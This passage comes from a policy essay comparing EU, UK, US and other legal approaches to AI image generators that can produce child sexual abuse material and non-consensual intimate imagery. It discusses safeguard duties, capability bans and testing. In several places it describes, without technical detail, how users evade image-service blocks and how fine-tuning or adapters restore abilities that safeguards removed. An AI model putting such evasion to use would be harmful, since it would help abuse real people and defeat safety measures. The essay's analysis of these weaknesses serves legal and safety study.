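These limits make the ban easier to justify as a restriction on free expression, but they also make it harder to build into a model. A developer can try to suppress nudity in general, but the ban is narrower and depends on whether the person depicted is real, who they are and whether they agreed. The developer can either suppress more than the law requires or check identity and consent outside the model.

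### Which safeguards count

Recital 12 lists measures a provider could use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, controlling prompts and outputs, filtering content, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on reports. The list is open-ended, so concept erasure and tamper-resistant safeguards could presumably count too.

Most of the listed measures work only if the provider controls the service. Data cleaning and refusal training are the main exceptions, because they change the model's weights.

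It is unclear how well the safeguards have to work. Article 5(1a) requires them to "reliably prevent" the prohibited output, but the recital is more lenient, accepting measures that match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The experiments with erasure and fine-tuning showed that the state of the art is still weak for open-weight models. A developer who used the best available methods might therefore comply even if the model could still produce the material.

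Closed services may also have trouble with the stricter wording. Köver writes that companies such as OpenAI and Google block requests for nude images of real people, but that users can get around these blocks. Providers must account for foreseeable evasion and correct misuse that they observe or that others report. A single successful evasion would probably not make a service illegal, but a provider who knew of a working method and did not block it would be in a much weaker position.

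### Open weights and adapters

Under the second test, what a provider must guard against depends heavily on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Rewording a prompt clearly does not count, nor does rerunning it with different starting noise, so a provider has to guard against both. Fine-tuning seems more likely to count because it changes the model's weights. If it does, the law does not require developers to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning attacks are the main weakness of open models.

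Adapters fall between these cases. Making one requires training, but using one may take only a download and a few clicks. If a court looked at what the user has to do, it might not consider adding an adapter a significant modification. The developer of the base model would then have to take common adapters into account. If the court looked instead at how much the adapter changes the model, the developer would probably not be responsible.

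The maker of the adapter may be liable separately. According to Köver, someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, has created a new system and is liable for it. This rule works well against a company that runs a nudification site on someone else's open model. The company is the provider of the site, and the site's purpose is enough to make it illegal, whatever the original developer did.

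The bans apply less clearly to a person who only uploads a file, because they cover AI *systems*. Under recital 97 of the AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. An adapter is even less complete, because it does nothing without a base model. In a commentary, Alexandersson describes uploading an adapter made for undressing people as illegal, but concedes that the ban may not cover distributing model weights in the same way as a finished system. The AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to prohibited systems, but that matters only if the file counts as part of a system.

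Under the regulation, a provider that learns people are evading a safeguard must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it distributed the system. Recital 12 gives open-source release as an example. The developer of an open model might have to publish a safer version and warn people about the old one.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans the day the bans took effect, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The new guidelines will complement the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, which cover the older bans in Article 5. Those earlier guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law with final authority. The new guidelines can shape how regulators treat adapters, but a developer who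 disagrees could still go to court.

### What the ban means for users

A deployer's use of a system is illegal only if its purpose is to make prohibited material, whether or not the system itself was legal. The rule therefore covers someone who tricks a well-guarded generator into producing NCII, but not someone who uses a badly guarded one to draw landscapes or who gets a prohibited image by accident.

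Alexandersson takes this to mean that a private person who makes such images on a home computer directly violates the AI Act. That reading is probably too broad, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional activity, and the 2026 regulation did not change the definition. Alexandersson also expects national criminal law to deal with most private users.

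National criminal law is strict on CSAM across the EU but varies more on synthetic images of adults. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but only when the maker also makes them accessible to the public and serious harm is likely. A man who makes synthetic nude images of a colleague and keeps them to himself may therefore fall outside both the AI Act and the directive's minimum, though his country's own law may go further.

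### Fines

A large company that violates the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The maximum fine varies greatly with turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €700 million. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could face at most €140,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business if it made a good profit. Authorities can also order a provider to withdraw an illegal system, which is probably the greater threat to a small operator, provided they can find the operator and enforce the order.

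### The first days of enforcement

Nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the morning the EU's ban took effect, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total of more than 38 million. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the only site that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law.

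Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photograph without consent. None rejected it because of its content. Eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites mostly seemed to rely on checkboxes and pop-up warnings about consent. At least two sent photographs to what they labelled as an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

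The test shows that the sites still worked, but it does not prove that they broke the law, because the person in the picture did not exist. An operator could argue that the site would have rejected a photograph of a real person, though that seems unlikely. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators should either get full access to how the sites process pictures or allow tests with photographs that real people donate.

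Results from the first day also tell us little about how well the ban will work. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and not all of them are ready:

- Germany gave the job to the Bundesnetzagentur, its network regulator, which reportedly received more than 40 new posts for its AI Act duties.
- Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, set up its AI office only five months before the ban began.
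- Austria had not yet named an authority, according to the country's Green party, Grüne (2026), which campaigned for the ban.

The Commission's AI Office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the regulation extends the Commission's powers to AI built into very large online platforms. The Commission would therefore probably handle a repeat of the Grok episode on X. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court.

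The Commission began by asking Google, Apple and Meta, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, what they were doing to keep nudification apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks. This may achieve more than fining small operators, because they depend on such companies for customers. Mantzarlis found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the sites, and that the sites still relied on services from Google and the internet company Cloudflare.

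### The UK: tools made for abuse

The UK has made some tools illegal in themselves. Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, it is an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The prosecution does not have to show that anyone generated an image. The tool can be a program or any other electronic information, which is broad enough to include an adapter, so the UK does not face the EU's question of whether a file counts as a system.

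This offence covers a tool only if someone made or adapted it for creating child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or helping to create it. A general image model does not meet that test merely because it can produce CSAM, and the offence does not require its developer to add safeguards. But a person who fine-tunes the same model for that purpose commits the offence before generating anything, as does a person who knowingly keeps the fine-tuned model.

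A second group of offences, in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, concerns "purported intimate image generators", meaning nudification tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, published in October 2026, explains to police how to apply these offences. The guidance is non-statutory, so the wording of the offences takes priority over it. As the title suggests, the offences mainly target people who make or supply the tools.

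The UK deals with users separately. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. This would protect the colleague in the earlier example even if the man never showed the images to anyone.

### The United States: mostly publication

The main federal law on NCII, the Take It Down Act of 2025, applies later in the process, making it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so. The law also covers "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. For images of adults, the publisher must also have intended to cause harm or actually caused it, and the law exempts matters of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim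 is a minor.

Since May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. It does not criminalize creating and keeping such an image of an adult, or releasing a model that can create one.

The US and the UK now both require removal within 48 hours, but the EU has no such deadline. *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) for the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, compares the EU unfavourably with both countries. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. Eight of the 50 were shown in manipulated images that were still online. The rest were linked in weaker ways, such as a page that placed a nudification tool beside the member's portrait. Shultz and colleagues want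 the EU ban to cover such pages, as well as the misuse of open-weight models.

Several US states prohibit more than publication, but their laws apply different tests. A Texas law in force since January 2026 prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. This test is so narrow that it cannot cover a general model, and even the operator of a nudification site might claim another purpose. Tennessee made it a felony in 2025 to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to create AI-generated CSAM, which is close to the British approach.

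California has focused on the businesses that keep deepfake pornography sites running. A 2025 law extends civil liability to those who knowingly help such a service, and a company that keeps supplying one after receiving notice may be treated as having known. The law reaches hosts and payment companies, which are easier to find than the operators and have more to lose, and it doesn't require anyone to decide what a model can do.

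In South Korea, it has been a crime since 2024 to knowingly possess or watch sexual deepfakes, so even someone who had no part in making or sharing them can go to prison.

### What the US Constitution allows

American lawmakers have less freedom to restrict images than European ones because the First Amendment protects most images as speech. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban child pornography even when it was not legally obscene, mainly because producing it harms real children. That reasoning applies less easily to fully synthetic pictures.

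In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that merely appeared to show a minor. The government had argued that such images might encourage abuse and make it harder to prosecute people for real ones. The Court found neither reason sufficient to ban speech that was not obscene and whose production had harmed no child.

Congress responded in 2003 with two narrower rules, one covering computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor and the other covering obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, including drawings. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the first rule is constitutional when no real child is involved. Prosecutors have a stronger case when a picture uses an identifiable child's face, because that child is a victim, and several appeals courts have upheld convictions for such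 images.

The obscenity rule also has a gap, because the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. In 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that decision to dismiss a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, but let the charges of producing and distributing them proceed. Prosecutors appealed, and the ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows that possession of a fully synthetic image is the hardest case for American law. The EU and the UK treat it much like possession of a photograph.

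AI also weakens one assumption behind *Ashcroft*, that producing a virtual image does not depend on harm to real children. A model may have learned from photographs of real abuse, as Thiel's findings about LAION-5B suggest, and its images would then depend on that harm. But this argument would not cover a model that had combined lawful pictures of children with adult pornography.

The supreme courts of Illinois, Minnesota and Vermont have upheld laws against sharing real intimate pictures of adults without their consent, largely to protect privacy. A deepfake reveals nothing private about the victim's body, so lawmakers must rely more on harm to her reputation and dignity. Bans on tools can also raise a free-speech problem, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that computer source code can be protected speech. It is uncertain whether this protection extends to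 model weights, because they are long lists of numbers that no person wrote and hardly anyone can read. A law against tools made for a criminal purpose is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than one against every model with a certain capability.

### Who may lawfully test a model

If a law requires effective safeguards, someone must be able to check that they work. This is possible, if awkward, for non-consensual intimate imagery, because adults can volunteer their own photographs. But directly testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material usually means committing a crime.

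The EU ban on CSAM generators does not apply where national law recognises that someone acted with a legal right. Recital 13 gives red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and evaluation as examples. Whether a company may run these tests therefore depends on the law of its own country. If that law has no suitable defence, the company has to show that its safeguards work without ever trying to generate the material they are meant to prevent.

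The UK addressed this more explicitly in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which allows the government to authorise testers. When it announced the plan, the government intended this for AI developers and child-protection groups such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The defence for authorised testers was not yet in operation when Mai and colleagues examined it. Developers in the United States have no comparable protection.

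## Should rules target capability or use?

Targeting either capability or use alone is not enough. A ban on releasing any model that can produce CSAM or NCII would, taken literally, cover almost every capable image generator, because no developer can show that a model lacks the ability or that an hour of fine-tuning would not add it. A law that punishes only making or sharing the images doesn't restrict lawful users, but it usually applies after the harm is done. Requiring reasonable safeguards reduces both problems and suits closed services well. For open models, how well this works depends largely on whether the developer has to plan for fine-tuning.

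### Three designs and who supports them

A capability ban forbids developers to release a model that can produce the content. A safeguard duty lets them release it if they have taken reasonable steps against foreseeable misuse. A use offence punishes whoever makes or shares the content and does not restrict the model. Lawmakers can combine these approaches. The EU now has a safeguard duty for providers alongside national offences for users, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) tells member states not to punish the same conduct twice.

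Among child-protection bodies, Thorn comes closest to proposing a capability ban. It recommends keeping depictions of children and adult sexual content out of the same training data. But its advice is voluntary, and it asks for best efforts rather than proof that a model cannot produce sexual depictions of children.

In *Addition to the AI Act*, written for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) propose banning only systems that let people create sexual deepfakes without reasonable safeguards, because they consider it virtually impossible to guarantee that nobody will get around a safeguard. A system would stay legal if its safeguards took considerable effort to bypass. Providers would have to test their safeguards regularly, and anyone who removed the safeguards from a model would be liable in place of its original developer.

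Other digital-rights groups are more wary. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) is a joint position of nine organisations, including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch itself. It accepts that the harm is severe, but says a developer should not be liable merely because other people can jailbreak, adapt or misuse its general-purpose system. Its position is closer to relying on use offences, though it acknowledges that the EU's distinction between systems made for abuse and systems with poor safeguards matters, at least in theory.

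Open-model developers have a related complaint about rules that ignore scale. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, objected in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* that an early draft of the Act treated a powerful new base model and a small fine-tuned improvement identically. The objection was about regulation in general, but it also applies to rules on sexual content because thousands of hobbyists publish modified image models.

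Casper and colleagues focus on technical safeguards and leave most regulatory questions aside, but their account of how open models differ from closed ones provides much of the argument for acting before release.

### The case for acting before release

The developer of an open model can make it safer only before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing such models in stages. A developer could first offer limited access, watch for unexpected uses, and change its safeguards before publishing the weights. A law that applies only to users gives the developer no reason to do this.

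Use on a home computer is also nearly impossible to detect. Alexandersson points out that the authorities can't block a model that people run themselves the way they could block an app. They would normally find out only if the user shared the images, a victim complained or the police came across them in another investigation.

There are also far fewer developers than users, and a regulator could realistically talk to every major developer.

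Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, defended the EU's ban by arguing that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough", according to the Commission. Her argument is persuasive for images that people can copy and repost indefinitely.

These are all reasons to regulate the release of a model, and a safeguard duty does that as well as a capability ban does. To justify a ban, its supporters would have to show that no safeguard is good enough. That is nearly true of open-weight models at present, but it also means their developers could comply with a ban only by not releasing them.

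### What a capability ban would cost

A developer would have to remove a lawful ability from its model to comply with a literal ban. The most likely choice is the ability to generate nudity and sexual content, because removing it affects both CSAM and NCII. But EDRi worries that even the EU's narrower rule could affect sex workers, consensual sexual expression between adults, information about reproductive health, and research.

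Giving up nudity would still not be enough, because the Pokémon experiment by Creţu and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning can probably restore what even a perfect filter withheld. A literal ban would therefore end the open release of any image model that can learn a new subject from a modest set of pictures.

Besides free software, people would lose other benefits of open weights, which Casper and colleagues credit with spreading control over AI more widely and making independent safety research possible. For example, the teams that showed how erased concepts return did most of their work on Stable Diffusion, and could not have examined or fine-tuned it as they did if its weights had been secret.

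A ban could also have unwanted effects. Alexandersson expects companies that face huge fines to block too much, and worries that governments could later use the same controls against other content. He also thinks people may switch to less restricted models from anonymous developers in other countries. This switching would weaken a safeguard duty too, but it would weaken a ban more, because users have more reason to look elsewhere when no lawful model does what they want. EDRi notes another gap, since companies in the EU may still develop prohibited systems and export them.

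A narrower law might require a technique, such as training-data filtering, instead of a result. Creţu and colleagues point out that neither policymakers nor academics agree on what data filtering means. Some use the term for removing the illegal images, others for removing one component of them, and only the second could limit what the model can combine. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work much better for whole technical subjects than for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. A developer could therefore comply with a law that required only "filtering" while barely limiting what its model can produce.

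### What use offences can and cannot do

A use offence matches the wrong more closely than a capability rule does. Lack of consent makes an intimate picture of an adult abusive, and EDRi argues that rules about body parts and identifiability miss this. A court can hear evidence about consent, which a model cannot detect from a picture. A use offence also applies whatever tool the offender chose, including ordinary photo-editing software, and doesn't require anyone to work out what a model can do.

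The main weakness of rules that target use is that they depend on catching people. Someone who makes images at home and never shares them may never be noticed, even where making them is a crime. Many of those who make non-consensual intimate images are teenagers, and prosecuting large numbers of them would be slow and often undesirable. The threat of punishment may deter some people, though Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found little sign that an expected law did so on the forums they followed. A law that the police enforced might deter more people.

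A conviction also comes late for the victim. It cannot undo the spread of the images, and with CSAM, creating the image is already a harm. Use offences are therefore a poor substitute for safeguards, but they are still necessary because some people will get past any safeguard.

### Images that nobody asked for

Use offences usually assume that the offender meant to do wrong, but a model may also produce illegal images by accident. *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested six prominent image generators with prompts that explicitly specified adults, varying the wording and the people's visible demographic features. All six produced some people whom age-estimation software classified as underage.

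Age estimation is error-prone, especially for people around eighteen, so some of those classified as underage may have looked like adults to a human. It also measured only apparent age, one of the two elements of CSAM. But the experiment suggests that someone who asks for a lawful picture of a nude adult might receive an image that the law treats as CSAM.

Punishing a user who accidentally generates a sexual image of someone who looks underage would make little sense, and the EU's ban on use expressly excludes accidental generation. The user can delete the picture but has no good way to prevent the next one. The developer can do more, for example by checking the apparent age of people in sexual images before showing them, or by training the model to draw adults who are clearly adults. There may be no offender to prosecute in such cases, which is one of the strongest arguments for putting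 some duty on developers.

### Can anyone test a capability?

A capability ban is only as good as the test for the capability. For CSAM, the law bars most developers from testing directly.

Even a lawful test provides only limited evidence that a model cannot produce prohibited images. To be 95% confident that a model produces one in fewer than one attempt in 10,000, a regulator would need about 30,000 attempts in a row without a success, which would take less than two days at five seconds each. But the result would cover only one way of writing prompts and one version of the model. Testing 100 prompting strategies on each of 20 fine-tuned versions would require 60 million images, or about nine and a half years on one processor. A large company could finish in five weeks with 100 processors, but a small open-source team probably could not afford to. Even after all these tests, an attacker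 might use a strategy that nobody had tested.

A person or a detector also has to judge the images. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless picture in a thousand would flag about 30 in a run of 30,000, so a model that had produced nothing illegal would appear to fail. A detector that missed illegal pictures could make a model that had produced them appear to pass.

Testing a model on a proxy concept can mislead, because the model may combine children with glasses more or less easily than with sexual content, depending on what its developer removed. A proxy written into law would also be easy to game. If the official test were a child wearing glasses, a developer could pass by erasing that combination, without making the model any safer. The regulator would therefore have to keep its proxies secret and change them often.

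A regulator could check, as Thorn suggests, whether a model can depict both children and adult sexual content. That test is legal and fairly easy to run. But it would turn a ban on producing illegal images into a ban on models with two lawful abilities, which few people have openly argued for. Under a similar test for non-consensual intimate imagery, almost any model that can depict nudity and edit a photograph would fail.

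A safeguard duty also requires testing, but the regulator's task is easier. The regulator compares what the developer did with what other developers have shown to be possible, and can examine documents as well as images. The developer does not have to prove that its model lacks an ability. However, a standard based on current practice will be low when current practice is poor. Still, none of the ten video developers that Kamachee and colleagues studied reported testing what their model could do after fine-tuning, so even a modest standard would require some of them to do more.

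### Four cases

The three designs lead to quite different results when applied to the ways people actually obtain these images:

| Case | Capability ban | Safeguard duty | Use offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudification app | Covers the app, and probably the general model behind it | Covers the app | Covers customers, but not always the operator |
| Closed general image service | Depends on whether filters count | Fits well | Covers users, whom the provider can often identify |
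| Open model trained on filtered data | Almost certainly forbids release | Probably allows release | Ignores the developer and rarely reaches users |
| Adapter on a hosting site | Unclear, because the file does nothing alone | Works better for the host than for the uploader | Covers people who make images with it |

Nudification apps are the easiest case in law because their operators advertise what the apps do. A court can judge an app's purpose without measuring how often it succeeds, so the EU and the UK both have rules about purpose. These rules work better here than a capability ban because they don't restrict the underlying model. They also work better than a use offence, which would require prosecuting individual customers of sites that receive millions of visits a month.

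None of the three designs solves the harder problem of enforcement. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras", according to NewsIreland.EU.

A ban on "capability" is ambiguous for a closed, general-purpose image service, because the model may be able to draw a prohibited image while filters stop every customer from getting one. If the ban applies to the model, the provider has to impair it even though the service is safe. If the ban applies to what customers can obtain, filters count toward compliance, and the ban becomes a duty to maintain safeguards that meet a very strict standard.

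An ordinary duty to maintain safeguards suits a hosted model, because its provider can monitor how people use it, fix weaknesses and change the settings for everyone at once. xAI's permissive settings for Grok would be hard to defend under such a duty. Providers' records can also help police identify users, so a law against using a model to produce prohibited content works better for hosted models than for models people run on their own computers.

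Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann would require image-editing services to obtain the consent of every real person depicted, except in art and satire. That may be too much for ordinary edits, since someone who brightens a holiday photograph can't ask every stranger on the beach. A requirement limited to nudity would be more practical, but it would need more than the consent checkboxes that nudification sites already use.

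Before releasing an open model, a developer might remove sexual images from the training data, erase what the model had still learned about nudity, and test the result with thousands of prompts. Someone else could then restore the model's ability to produce nudity with an hour of fine-tuning. A capability ban would make the release illegal despite the developer's precautions, while a use offence would treat the developer the same as one that had taken none.

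Under a safeguard duty, the developer could probably release the model. The duty would be more useful if it required a staged release and published tests of what happens after fine-tuning. Compliance would take the developer time, and some safeguards reduce image quality, but both drawbacks are much smaller than not being able to release the model. The public would get only modest protection, mainly against people who neither fine-tune models nor download other people's modified versions.

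Adapters are the most awkward case for a capability ban, because a small file can supply what the base model lacks. The ban would have to apply to combinations of adapters and base models. If a site held 30,000 adapters and each one worked with 100 versions of a base model, there would be three million pairs to test, and more combinations if users could load two adapters at once. The maker of an adapter also can't build many safeguards into it, since the person who downloads it controls everything else.

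The adapter's purpose also matters. If the uploader advertises it for undressing people, a rule about purpose should be enough, provided that the law covers files as well as complete systems. An adapter that depicts an actress in ordinary clothes is harder to judge, because the same file could have been made for a film with her consent, or by a stranger for users who will add the nudity themselves.

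The host is in the best position to act on this. Casper and colleagues warn that open models pass through many hands, often in several countries, which makes it difficult to establish who is responsible for a harm. A hosting site is a single identifiable organisation, and it can demand proof of consent, remove files and scan adapters for signs that someone has specialised them for CSAM. Alexandersson thinks the EU's rules on illegal content may lead hosts to remove model weights and adapters, but says it is still unclear how far this will go. Users will save some of the files and move them elsewhere, as they did in 2025. Even so, a duty on hosts would apply before thousands of people download a file, whereas enforcing a use offence means pursuing each of them afterwards.

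### Is quick fine-tuning a "significant technical modification"?

The EU's safeguard duty does not extend to evasion that requires a "significant technical modification", so the careful developer's case depends on whether fine-tuning counts as one. A court or regulator could measure significance in at least three ways: by computing power, by effort, or by the effect on the model's output.

Computing power is the easiest to measure, and European regulators already use it for a related purpose. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, discusses a threshold for deciding when someone who modifies a general-purpose model has created a new one. The threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original. For Stable Diffusion 2, that would be tens of thousands of processor-hours, while fine-tuning such a model can take less than one processor-hour.

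By that measure, no ordinary fine-tuning would be significant. Using the same threshold in the new ban would therefore make the developer responsible for resisting attacks that use up to a third as much compute as the original training. That is close to the security target that Creţu and colleagues propose, and far beyond what any safeguard has achieved. The threshold was meant to spare people who make small changes from the full duties of a model provider, but in the ban it would make the original developer answer for those changes.

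Measuring effort leads to much the same conclusion. Fine-tuning once required some technical skill, but Creţu and colleagues report that web services have begun to offer one-click personalisation. Loading an adapter someone else has made is easier still. It is hard to call a change significant in any everyday sense when an untrained person can make it in a few minutes.

A small adapter can still completely change what a model produces. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank ways of customising a model, from better prompts at the low end to distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, at the high end. They place fine-tuning, including LoRA adapters, just below distillation. To decide whether a change is substantial, they would combine a compute threshold with a check on whether the change introduces or increases a risk.

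The risk check is essential for image models, because the computing power used to change a model has almost no bearing on the harm the change can do. If increased risk is enough to make a change substantial, an undressing adapter would qualify however small it is, but if the change must also exceed the compute threshold, hardly any adapter would.

Hacker and Holweg, writing mostly about language models, argue that the duties of whoever modifies a model should grow with both the extent of the change and the likely harm. They would rarely hold the original developer responsible for problems that come only from someone else's use, with exceptions such as a failure to warn about known limits. They also suggest keeping an unmodified copy for comparison. With an image model, an investigator could run the same prompt and starting noise with and without an adapter. If the prohibited content appeared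 only with the adapter, its maker would probably be to blame, but the test would not be conclusive because erased concepts can return after harmless fine-tuning.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one phrase in the EU regulation to settle both who answers for the altered model and what the original developer should have prepared for. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann are surely right that whoever removed the safeguards should answer for the altered model, at least when they did so on purpose. But fine-tuning is cheap, common and foreseeable, so it would be strange to let the original developer disregard it. The phrase concerns only the developer's preparations, which is a good reason not to count quick fine-tuning as significant under it. The person who did the fine-tuning should still be liable for the result.

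The regulation requires only reasonable measures, which a determined attacker might still defeat. It therefore would not have to make developers liable just because others can adapt their models, which is an objection EDRi might raise. But "reasonable" is vague and the fines are large, so cautious developers may keep their weights private or remove far more than the law requires.

Regulators could reduce that risk by naming the attacks a developer has to test and how much computing time to allow for each. Allowing more time would make the duty stricter. If they required a safeguard to survive 100 processor-hours of deliberate fine-tuning on sexual images, probably no open image model that can depict people would pass, and the duty would amount to a capability ban. They could start instead with accidental damage, by requiring that nudity stay rare after an ordinary user fine-tunes the model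 on harmless pictures. ResAlign's results suggest that developers could already meet a modest version of such a standard.
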